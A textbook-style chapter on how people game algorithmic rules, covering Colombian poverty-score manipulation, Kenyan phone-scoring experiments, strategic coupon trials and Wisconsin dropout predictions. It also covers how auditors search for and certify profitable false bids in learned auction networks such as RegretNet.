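Threat models and estimates of a distribution map both depend on facts about how real people respond. These facts are hard to get because different causes can produce data that look the same. When recorded features shift after a rule comes into use, applicants may have lied, they may have changed what they do, or an official may have altered the records.

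### Too many families just under the line

In 1994 Colombia began a household survey called the Census of the Poor to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door, and a formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. Each municipality ran the interviews and processed the answers itself. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

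The central government gave municipal officials the formula sometime after July 1997. Until then, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years.

This pattern, called bunching, is evidence of manipulation because living conditions don't change abruptly at 47. Suppose a town would have about 1,000 families at each score from 45 to 50 without manipulation, but its records show 1,300 at each score from 45 to 47 and 700 at each score from 48 to 50. About 900 families probably have true scores above 47 but recorded scores at or below it. Researchers can make this estimate without knowing any family's true score.

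Camacho and Conover checked several explanations other than manipulation. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and these aren't concentrated below 47. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 asked similar questions of people who had nothing to gain from a low score, and scores calculated from those answers show no jump. A recession in 1999 made people poorer, but that would have shifted the whole distribution, and the 2003 survey shows no sign of a break at a single score.

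Because the jump alone doesn't show who cheated, Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously alike. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all scored 31 and had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Families copying from their neighbours could hardly have produced this pattern. Recalculating scores from the recorded answers mostly gave the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the score itself.

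Local politicians had a motive, since eligibility could win votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous election had been close. A rise of one standard deviation in competitiveness went with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. At other times, Camacho and Conover found no such relationship. The jump was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers or community organisations, where officials were presumably more likely to be caught. These are correlations, but together with the copied answers they are good evidence that officials were involved in the manipulation. A threat model for this rule would need to include the person who enters the data, who doesn't appear in the bank example.

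Bunching also misses some manipulation. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 add nothing to the jump at 47, because whoever invented their answers gave them a score well below the cutoff. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that 3 million people had false scores, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They can't say how many of these people were poor but had been missed by the formula, in which case the cheating did some good.

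The Colombian records also don't rule out lying by households, and there were stories of families hiding their possessions. An Indonesian experiment by Banerjee and colleagues offers cleaner evidence of how households misreport. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census reduced reported ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. Some families may have got rid of a television in response, but most of the difference is probably false reporting. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found bunching at a benefit cutoff in Georgia's national welfare programme and traced it to households. They used surveys alongside the official records to study which families manipulated their scores and how.

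### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Bunching shows how people responded to one rule, but an institution choosing between rules needs to know how hard each feature is for people to change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight set out to measure this in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Lenders there offer loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones, and at the time 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations barred the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

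In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed how each person normally used their phone. In other weeks the app offered to pay for one action, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Offers were assigned at random, so differences in behaviour between people with different offers measure the response. People sent about 25 more texts that week for each US cent offered per text, but called only 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours.

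To turn responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that costs grow with the square of the change, as they did for the simulated bank's applicants. If changing a feature by d units costs ½ × a × d², where a is a number specific to the feature, someone earning w per unit will change it by

d = w ÷ a

A large response to a small payment therefore means a low value of a. The estimates, in cents, were 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls, so paying one cent per text would produce about 29 more texts, and paying one cent per call would produce about 1.7 more calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th.

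Björkegren and colleagues then fitted two rules that predicted income from three features each. They fitted the ordinary rule to data from normal weeks, and the adjusted rule to minimise the error expected after everyone had shifted their behaviour by the amount the formula gives. High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule deducted 0.107 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send, but it kept most of the weight on calls.

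In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Other offers paid people for appearing intelligent or active. The rule each person faced and whether they saw its formula were chosen at random. The table gives the typical error in the payment (the root mean squared error) across all three traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
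|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks, nothing to gain | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When both formulas were public, the cost-aware rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's. This was only 8% higher than the ordinary rule's error when its formula was secret, so a lender in this setting could have published a cost-aware formula with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

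The evidence for this last comparison is weaker than the evidence on costs. Payments averaged about $3, so the errors were as large as the payments, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. Each figure for a public formula comes from fewer than 260 person-weeks. People who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, both of which it rewarded, but the standard errors were 9 and 15. The figures here are from the 2020 version of the paper, which Björkegren and colleagues have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

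The Kenyan design isolates real changes in behavior that don't improve the true outcome. The app recorded phone use automatically, so participants couldn't lie about it, and no official was involved in scoring them. Participants did send the texts, but doing so didn't make them richer. The cost model leaves out changes that improve the true outcome, so it wouldn't help a bank distinguish an idle card from a repaid debt. A study of a few months can't show what tricks people would discover over several years. To compensate, the researchers ran focus groups on the best ways to game each feature and had participants discuss them when they joined.

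Measured costs can spare an operator many rounds of retraining. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded. Refitting it to all the data so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, and to 2.1 after 100 rounds. The cost-aware rule started at 1.9. When the researchers gave it double the true costs and left out how the features interact, its error was 10.8, still far lower than the ordinary rule's first two errors.

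Few operators can run an experiment like this, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their predictions generally implied that the behaviors were easier to change than the experiment found, but the implied difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. An auditor with no experimental data could use such predictions to rank features by how easy they are to fake.

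### Why an ordinary trial picks the wrong customers

Online sellers often use A/B tests to decide which customers to offer a coupon. They give the coupon to customers at random, compare profits with and without it in each group, and then offer it to the groups where it raised profits. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2025) shows that this can pick the wrong rule when customers can choose which group they appear to belong to. For example, the Chinese retailer Alibaba offered discounts to some customers who had left a product in their online cart for a day. Zhang and colleagues found that customers then left more items in their carts, which they might otherwise have bought at once.

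In an invented example, a seller makes $10 on each sale, or $5 if the customer has a coupon. Its 40 reluctant customers leave the item in their cart and buy it only with a coupon, while its 60 keen customers buy it straight away at full price. Without coupons, the seller makes $600.

In the A/B test, the seller sends coupons at random, so nobody gains by leaving an item in their cart. The results correctly show that a coupon gains $5 from each customer who leaves an item in their cart and loses $5 on everyone else. The seller expects to make $800 by sending coupons to everyone with an item in their cart. But once it does this, keen customers can get $5 off by waiting a day. If the amount they would give up to avoid waiting is spread evenly between $0 and $10, half of them will wait, and the seller will make $650.

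A second A/B test wouldn't reveal the problem. The carts now belong to 40 reluctant customers and 30 keen ones, and a coupon still gains 71 cents per cart on average, so the seller would see no reason to change the policy. But the seller would make more, $667, by sending coupons to a random two thirds of the carts, because the average reward for waiting would fall to $3.33 and only 20 keen customers would wait.

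Munro proves that the best rule can involve this kind of randomness, even for groups that benefit from the treatment on average. The best rule depends on who changes their behaviour. If an offer mostly attracts customers the seller wants to reach, such as experts who would make good use of a product upgrade, an ordinary cutoff is best. Munro suggests that Alibaba might have earned more by sending the discount to 80% of the customers it targeted.

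An A/B test can't find the right probability because it doesn't change what customers gain by switching groups. Munro's experiment tries out different rules instead:

1. Announce the chance of a coupon for each group.
2. Let a new batch of customers respond, and record the average profit.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the results so far, with an estimate of its uncertainty, and use it to choose the next rule to try.

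In the example, chances of 0, ½ and 1 would give profits of $600, $662.50 and $650, which suggests a peak between ½ and 1. The method, called Bayesian optimisation, needs no estimate of what waiting costs people, but it assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the rule and that customers respond to the current rule without planning ahead.

Munro also ran an experiment in which online workers changed an observed signal when a valuable treatment depended on it. In a simulation that used the data, the method found good rules after a few rounds. A seller using it in practice would have to watch for other changes between rounds, since a rule tried in a busy month could look better than it is. The method also doesn't show why a rule works, whereas the Kenyan costs can be used to predict responses to any linear rule built on the same features.

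Björkegren and colleagues avoided randomizing their rule because people facing a random rule don't fully know how the operator will treat them. Munro's model assumes that the seller can send as many coupons as it likes. But when places are limited, as at a university, the standard each applicant must meet depends on how the others respond. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* develops a method for that case and tests it in a simulation based on a US education survey.

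### Did a high-risk label help anyone graduate?

Wisconsin used a real system like the earlier example of a school that helps pupils it expects to drop out. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department predicted which pupils in the middle grades would finish high school on time. A prediction that a pupil would drop out was meant to prompt help that would prevent it from coming true. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether the predictions had this effect.

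The system ranked pupils well. In four year groups with about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with under 70% of those labelled high-risk. These figures don't measure whether the labels helped. High-risk pupils would have graduated less often even without the labels, and any help that worked would have made the predictions look less accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils just above and just below a cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. The system estimated each pupil's chance of graduating, usually added a margin of about 0.03, and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. A pupil at 0.784 and one at 0.786 are almost equally likely to graduate without help, but only the first gets the label. For the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates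 on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The high-risk label was estimated to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and moving from low to moderate risk by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation, but the data are also consistent with no effect. An earlier randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

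This method would have failed in Colombia because officials moved selected families below the cutoff of 47, so the families on either side were no longer alike. Camacho and Conover warn researchers against using it there. In Wisconsin, the state calculated the scores from more than 40 features with a model it refitted every year, so it would have been hard for a school to push a chosen pupil just over the cutoff. An auditor should check whether scores bunch near a cutoff before trusting any comparison around it.

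Even without manipulation, the comparison covers only pupils near the cutoff, so it can't show whether the system helped a pupil with a 30% chance of graduating, who may have needed quite different help. Schools could also see the score, and a counsellor who used it would have treated pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 alike, leaving no difference to measure. The study also can't show which kinds of help worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did.

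If the help did work, retraining the model would eventually have undermined it. Pupils who graduated because of the help would enter the training data as graduates, so the next model would rate similar pupils as lower risk, and schools would turn their attention to others. This would have taken years to show up, because the state had to wait to see who graduated. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

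Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the second's. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so help that raised each pupil's chances by five percentage points would have produced about as many extra graduates in either. Under a rule based only on schools and districts, a family would also have almost nothing to misreport, though it could still move house. The rule's main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

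## Testing a learned auction for profitable false bids

An auditor with a copy of a learned auction's trained network can enter any bid and see what it would win and what the bidder would pay. Submitting a false bid takes no effort, so the auditor doesn't need an experiment like the Kenyan one to measure how hard misreporting is. But there are too many bids to try them all. With ten items and 1,000 possible prices for each, one bidder has 10^30 bids to choose from. Auditors therefore search for profitable bids much as attackers search for images that fool a classifier.

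### Training RegretNet

Dütting and colleagues named their auction network RegretNet. Its allocation part outputs each bidder's probability of getting each item, and its payment part outputs what fraction of the allocation's expected value the bidder pays. Suppose a truthful bidder values two items at 0.9 and 0.4 and gets them with probabilities of 0.5 and 1. The bidder's allocation has an expected value of 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85. If the payment fraction is 0.6, the bidder pays 0.51 and has a utility of 0.85 − 0.51 = 0.34.

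The expected regret of bidder i is

regret_i = average over v of [ maximum over b of u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) − u_i(v_i; v_i, v_−i) ]

Here v is a table of everyone's true values, v_i is bidder i's row, and v_−i is the other rows. The utility u_i(v_i; b, v_−i) is what bidder i gets by bidding b when the others bid truthfully. If every table of values can occur, the auction is strategyproof exactly when this regret is zero for all bidders.

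The training loss combines regret with the seller's revenue:

loss = −revenue + sum of (λ_i × regret_i) + (ρ/2) × (sum of regrets)²

The weights λ_i and ρ set how much revenue the network must give up to reduce regret. Every 100 batches, the training program raises λ_i by ρ times bidder i's remaining regret, so regret that persists becomes more expensive. Training mostly raises revenue at first and reduces regret later. Each round has five steps:

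1. Take a batch of 128 tables of true values from a training set of 640,000.
2. For each bidder in each table, start from some false bid and improve it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on that bidder's utility, keeping the network fixed.
3. Compute revenue from the truthful bids, and regret from the utility that each false bid adds.
4. Hold the false bids fixed and move the network's parameters a small step to lower the loss.
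5. Save the false bids as starting points for the next time the same tables come up.

For one bidder and two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best strategyproof auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, with a measured regret below 0.001. Dütting and colleagues explain that the network can earn more than this optimum because its regret isn't quite zero.

### The same two loops as adversarial training

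Dütting and colleagues remark in a footnote that their search for false bids "has a flavor of adversarial learning". An and Du call it an adversarial misreport search. The two training procedures match step by step:

| | Adversarial training | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Photos with correct labels | Invented tables of true values |
| Start of the inner search | A random image within the limit | A false bid, later the one saved from the previous pass |
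| Inner step | Change the pixels to raise the classifier's loss | Change one bidder's bids to raise that bidder's utility |
| Limit on the change | A few brightness steps | The whole range of possible values |
| Outer step | Lower the loss on the altered photos | Raise revenue on truthful bids and lower regret |

Both outer steps hold the result of the inner search fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for regret too, if the inner search finds something close to the true maximum.

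Finding the most profitable false bid is harder than finding an adversarial image because the bid can be much further from the true value. Mądry and colleagues' image attack ended at similar losses wherever it started, but every starting point was close to the original image. A bidder with a value of 0.9 may do best by bidding 0.1, and a search over the whole range can get stuck at many more local optima.

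### A search that stops too early

Suppose an auction gives one item to the highest bidder and charges 80% of the winning bid. A bidder who values the item at 0.9 faces a rival bid of 0.5. If the bidder truthfully bids 0.9, they pay 0.72 and gain 0.18. If they bid just above 0.5, they still win, but pay about 0.40 and gain almost 0.50, so their regret from bidding truthfully is 0.32.

Gradient ascent from the truthful bid approaches this answer in steps. While the bidder is winning, its utility falls by 0.8 for each unit it adds to its bid, so with a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the bid by 0.08. After two steps the bid is 0.74, the payment is 0.592 and the utility is 0.308. An auditor who stopped there would report a regret of 0.308 − 0.18 = 0.128, only 40% of the true figure. With a step size of 0.001, 300 steps would lower the bid to 0.66 and give a regret of 0.192.

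A step that is too large can make the bidder lose the item. A step size of 1, for example, would take the bid from 0.9 to 0.1. Any bid below 0.5 gives a utility of zero, so the gradient there is also zero and the search stops. About half of all random starting bids fall in this range, so a search from any of them would never move. RegretNet outputs probabilities instead of a single winner, which turns the sudden drop at 0.5 into a slope, but the gradient can still be tiny on either side of that slope.

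This auction also shows that a false bid can benefit both the bidder and the seller. If the rival bids 0.95, the truthful bidder loses and the seller earns 0.76 from the rival. By bidding 0.96 instead, the bidder wins, pays 0.768 and gains 0.132. The seller earns slightly more, and the change leaves the rival worse off. An attack that only looked for bids that reduce revenue would miss this false bid.

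Regret is also calculated as if the bidder knew the rivals' bids, which most real bidders don't. Suppose the bidder can't see the rival's bid, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its best bid is about 0.56, which gains 0.09 more on average than bidding truthfully. The average regret is higher, at 0.34, because the search can adjust the bid to each rival bid. Low regret is therefore a strong guarantee, but high regret doesn't show how much a poorly informed bidder would gain.

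### Later auction networks

RegretNet's inner loop searches separately for each bidder's best false bid on each table of values, although similar tables usually have similar best false bids. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) replaces the loop with a second network, the misreporter, which takes the true values as input and outputs a false bid for every bidder. The paper's system, ALGnet, updates the misreporter 100 times for each update of the auction network. Early in training, it also occasionally resets the misreporter. The misreporter's objective is the bidders' utility rather than the seller's loss, so the game isn't zero-sum.

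Rahme and colleagues also changed the auction network's objective. RegretNet's penalty weights follow a schedule that someone has to tune for each auction size. When they used the schedule for one bidder and two items to train an auction with five bidders and ten items, revenue was about 30% lower than with the right schedule. ALGnet's loss has no such weights. It mainly rewards a high value of

√revenue − √regret

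The formula comes from a result about auctions with one bidder. Any such auction with revenue P and regret R can be converted into a strategyproof one that earns at least (√P − √R)². The seller cuts every price by the same percentage and gives the bidder whichever offer it then likes best, so the bidder gains nothing by misreporting. A percentage discount saves the bidder more on expensive offers, which limits how far it will move towards cheap ones.

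By this measure, a seller who earns 1.01 with a regret of 0.02 would do better to accept 1.00 and halve the regret, because the revenue guaranteed after conversion would rise from 0.75 to 0.81. Even a small regret can matter. RegretNet's revenue of 0.554 with a regret of 0.001 would convert to a guaranteed 0.508, while selling the two items as a bundle earns 0.544 with no regret. The conversion gives only a lower limit, and Rahme and colleagues describe extending it to several bidders as a major open problem.

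*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which uses the attention layers found in language models. The order of the bidders and items doesn't affect its result, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes. The designer chooses a regret budget, such as 0.1% of revenue, and the training program adjusts the weight on regret to use up that budget. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer earned 6.12 in revenue, compared with 5.59 for RegretNet under the same budget.

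Ivanov and colleagues recognised that the extra revenue might come from a worse search for false bids, so they tested each network with the false bids computed for the others. RegretFormer's regret in the large auction was 0.00222 with its own false bids and 0.00178 with those from either of two other networks, which gave no sign of a problem. They also found that EquivariantNet, which earned high revenue across auctions of several sizes, had much more regret than its own search had found. But the test could still miss profitable false bids, because false bids computed for one network tend to work less well on another, as adversarial examples do, and all the bids came from similar gradient searches.

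### How much regret the usual tests missed

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran each network's standard test on the other networks. The tests used 10,000 sets of values for three bidders and ten items, with each value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The table gives the measured regret, and each test's heading lists its step size, number of starting points and number of steps.

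| Network | RegretNet's test (0.1; 1,000; 2,000) | ALGnet's test (0.001; 300; 300) | RegretFormer's test (0.1; 1; 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's regret rose from 0.00517 under its own test to 0.144 under ALGnet's, a 28-fold increase that You et al. attribute to the smaller steps in ALGnet's test. RegretNet's test takes over 20 times as many steps as ALGnet's but found less than a tenth as much regret in RegretFormer. On the other two networks, ALGnet's test found the least regret of the three. An auditor therefore can't rely on one setting for every auction, and taking more steps doesn't make up for an unsuitable step size.

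They then varied the length of the search on ALGnet. With 300 starting points, the measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00389 after 500 and 0.00467 after 2,000. ALGnet's standard 300-step search had therefore found only a third of the regret found in 2,000 steps. Extra starting points helped much less once the search was long enough. At 2,000 steps, going from 300 to 1,000 starting points raised the measured regret only to 0.00478.

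For five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starting points and 100 steps took three hours and found a regret of 0.00015. With 1,000 steps instead, the search took 31 hours and found 0.00510. The longest search, with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, took 216.9 hours and found only slightly more, 0.00524. But an auditor who had run only the 31-hour search couldn't have known that a longer one would add so little.

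### Checking one item at a time

You et al. propose a check that needs much less computation and no gradients. For each item, it tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids while keeping the bidder's other bids truthful, and records the largest gain. The biggest of these gains is a lower bound on the bidder's regret, because a bidder who may change all its bids may also change only one. With ten items, the check needs 10,000 evaluations per bidder, instead of the 10^30 needed to try every combination of those bids.

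The bound can be well below the true regret when false bids on several items pay off together. If the bidder in the 80% auction faced two such sales at once, it could gain 0.32 on each, so its regret would be 0.64, but the bound would be 0.32. You et al. therefore also add up the single-item gains, which gives the correct 0.64 here. The sum is only an estimate, though. It would count a discount twice if a false bid on either item were enough to earn it, and would miss the discount if it required false bids on both.

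The guided search by You and colleagues uses the single-item results to choose where gradient ascent starts. One starting point combines the best false bids for all the items, and each of the others changes the bid on a single item. For ten items this makes 11 starting points, which was enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. For RegretFormer, they added 240 more, made up of random bids and random variations on the truthful bid and the combined false bid.

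| ALGnet auction | Standard test | Single-item bound | Guided search | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.00071 | 0.00059 | 0.00071 | 0.00072 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 0.00156 | 0.00217 | 0.00473 | 0.00472 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 0.00248 | 0.00249 | 0.00525 | 0.00524 |

The benchmark is an exhaustive grid search in the smallest auction and a long gradient search in the others. With three bidders and ten items, the standard test found less regret than the single-item bound, so it must have missed profitable bids. With five bidders, its result was almost equal to the bound, although it had found less than half of the regret. A result above the bound is therefore weak evidence that a search has worked.

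Guided search took 1.19 hours for the largest auction, compared with 216.9 for the benchmark. With three bidders and ten items, it found the same regret for RegretNet as before, 0.00162, but found a regret of 0.366 for RegretFormer, about 70 times the figure from RegretFormer's own test. RegretFormer's revenue in that auction was 6.18 and RegretNet's was 5.54. You and colleagues conclude that the extra revenue probably came from giving up strategyproofness. They also tested CITransNet, which takes public information about the bidders and items as an extra input. Its measured regret for three bidders and ten items rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482.

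RegretFormer's true regret may be higher than 0.366. ALGnet's test had already raised the measured regret to 0.144, and a better choice of starting points then more than doubled it. Only for auctions with two items did You and colleagues have an exhaustive search to confirm their results. An and Du describe even the stronger searches as "attacker-class dependent", meaning that the measured regret reflects only the kinds of search someone has tried.

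If a learned auction earns more than any strategyproof auction could, some false bids must be profitable, even if no one has found one. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, compute an upper bound on strategyproof revenue for a given distribution of values and find that RegretNet's revenue can exceed it. The size of the excess is a poor measure of the regret. For one bidder and two items, Rahme and colleagues' conversion implies that revenue of 0.554 against an optimum of 0.550 requires a regret of only about 0.000007. A network can also have substantial regret while earning less than the upper bound.

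### Changing features inside a trained auction

A search can find profitable false bids without showing what in the network makes them profitable. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, studied this in an auction network called CITransNet, trained for two bidders and five items. One of its layers represents each pairing of a bidder and an item by 64 numbers that are hard to interpret individually. Kong and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a set of 512. Replacing the original numbers with the rewritten ones changed each auction's allocation probabilities by a total of 0.003 on average, so the features keep nearly all the information the auction uses.

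They then switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it, and measured outcomes such as revenue, a bidder's utility and the share of its allocated value that a bidder pays. For 165 features, the chosen outcome moved steadily in the direction they had predicted. They repeated the search for false bids in each altered network. Strengthening a feature significantly raised the measured regret in 26 cases, lowered it in 17 and had no clear effect in the other 122.

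The features that increased regret most were connected with what bidders pay and keep. Doubling one that raises a bidder's utility added 0.033 to regret, and doubling one that lowers the share a bidder pays added 0.030. This is plausible because a network that charges very little for some bids gives other bidders more reason to imitate them. The reductions in regret were much smaller, with even the largest below 0.001 per unit of feature strength (doubling a feature adds one unit).

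These figures also depend on the search for false bids. Kong and colleagues used 20 starting points and 200 steps of size 0.001, repeated three times. CITransNet's standard test uses 100 starting points with the same steps, and You and colleagues found that it missed most of the regret in a similar five-item auction, measuring 0.00011 where a stronger search found 0.00069. The small reductions in measured regret after a change to the network could therefore mean that the best false bid became less profitable, or only that it became harder to find, as with the classifier defences that only broke the attacker's gradient. The increases of about 0.03 are more convincing, since they are over 40 times the regret that the stronger search found in the similar network.

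A language model wrote a description of each feature, such as one that is active when a bidder wins almost everything for a small payment. The descriptions were then used to predict whether a feature was active in new auctions, half of which had it active. Predictions that a feature was active were right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the descriptions are only a rough guide. An auditor could still use the features to decide which auctions to search hardest, for example those where a feature that raises regret is strongly active. Any false bid found this way would need testing in the unaltered network, because that is the one bidders will face.

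### A test procedure

These results suggest how to test a learned auction while its parameters stay fixed. Bids meant to influence a later version need a different test.

1. **Vary the starting points.** Use the truthful bid, random bids, the best false bid for each item and a combination of those bids. Keep the best bid that each search passes through, since the last one may have overshot.
2. **Vary the step size.** Try values from 0.1 down to 0.001, and include the settings that exposed other networks. Smaller steps need longer searches to cover the same distance.
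3. **Lengthen the search until regret stops rising.** Double the number of steps, then the number of starting points, and plot the results. If the curve flattens, change the method of search before concluding that there is nothing more to find.
4. **Compute the single-item bound.** If the gradient search gives a lower figure, it has failed. Where someone has computed a ceiling on strategyproof revenue, compare the auction's revenue with that too.
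5. **Recalculate every gain.** Enter each false bid into the original network and work out the bidder's utility from its true values. A gain that survives this is proof that the bid pays, however the auditor found it.
6. **Report the largest gains as well as the average.** If one table of values in 100 lets a bidder gain 0.3 and the others allow nothing, the average regret is only 0.003.
7. **Report the search budget.** Give the number of starting points, the step sizes, the number of steps, the number of tables tested and the computing time, and describe the result as "at least" the figure found. In the 80% auction, a reader who sees "at least 0.128, from one starting point and two steps" knows to keep searching, but one who sees only "0.128" may take it for the true regret.

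## Proving a limit on what a false bid can gain

A search for false bids can only give a lower bound on a bidder's regret, while a proof can give an upper bound by showing that no bid gains more than some amount. If a search finds a false bid that gains 0.010 and a proof rules out any gain above 0.012, the regret lies between those two values and the auditor can stop searching.

An auditor can prove a limit on what a false bid can gain in a trained auction network by solving exactly for the most profitable false bid. A designer can instead restrict training to auctions in which a truthful bid is always best.

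### Writing the network as an integer program

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, adapted a method for certifying image classifiers to RegretNet. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum x through a rectified linear unit, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum is already a linear equation, but the unit isn't linear. Suppose x must lie between −2 and 3, and add a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. The unit's output y is then the only number that satisfies

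y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 3δ, y ≤ x + 2(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal x. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0.

The conditions for every unit turn the network into an integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can then maximise one bidder's utility over all its possible bids. It splits the problem into cases by fixing some of the δs, and computes a ceiling on the utility in each case by letting the other δs take any value between 0 and 1. It discards every case whose ceiling is below the utility of the best bid found so far. When no cases remain, no bid can give the bidder a higher utility than the best one found.

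RegretNet needed some changes before this would work. It turns scores into allocation probabilities with softmax, which uses exponentials, and linear constraints can't represent exponentials exactly. Curry and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the final probabilities add up to 1. Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14.

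RegretNet's payment is also a problem because it is the product of a fraction and the value of the allocation, both of which depend on the bid. Curry and colleagues either used a slower solver that can handle products, or let the network output the payment directly and penalised it in training for charging bidders more than their allocation was worth. The two-bidder network trained with this penalty still overcharged truthful bidders in 4.6% of cases, by at most 0.0083.

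The table gives their results for two bidders and two items, with values between 0 and 1. "Fast" means that training also pushed each unit toward being always on or always off, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

| Network | Bidder | Regret found by search | Certified regret | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment as a fraction | 1 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 13.9 |
| | 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 17.4 |
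| Payment as a fraction, fast | 1 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 5.8 |
| | 2 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 7.5 |
| Direct payment, fast | 1 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5.5 |
| | 2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 2.5 |

A gradient search of 1,000 steps found an average regret only 53% to 68% as large as the certified average. The two averages come from different random sets of values, so the percentages are approximate, but the search fell short for every network. At a few sets of values, a bidder could gain about 0.1, which is higher than the average. The solver returns the best false bid along with its gain, so an auditor can enter that bid into the network and confirm the result.

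Each certificate covers one bidder at one set of true values. An average over 1,000 random sets is a good estimate of the expected regret, but it puts no limit on what a bidder could gain at a set nobody checked. Computing time also rises quickly with the number of items, because each item adds a dimension to the bids the solver must cover. With three bidders and three items, each certificate took an average of 72 seconds to compute. Certifying all three bidders at 10,000 sets of values, the number used in the usual search tests, would take about 25 days on the same desktop computer.

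An auditor who receives an ordinary RegretNet can't use this method as it stands, because it requires changing the network before training. Curry and colleagues trained their direct-payment networks to imitate an ordinary RegretNet, but a certificate for the imitation doesn't prove a limit for the original.

### Checking every set of bids at once

An auction of a single item with no randomness can be checked for all sets of values at once. Myerson's 1981 work implies that such an auction is strategyproof if a winner who raises its bid always still wins, and pays the lowest bid that would have won. If the auction charges that price, the auditor only has to check who wins. Suppose a bidder would win with a bid of 0.4 but lose with 0.6, with the other bids unchanged. If it valued the item at 0.6, it would gain at least 0.2 by bidding 0.4.

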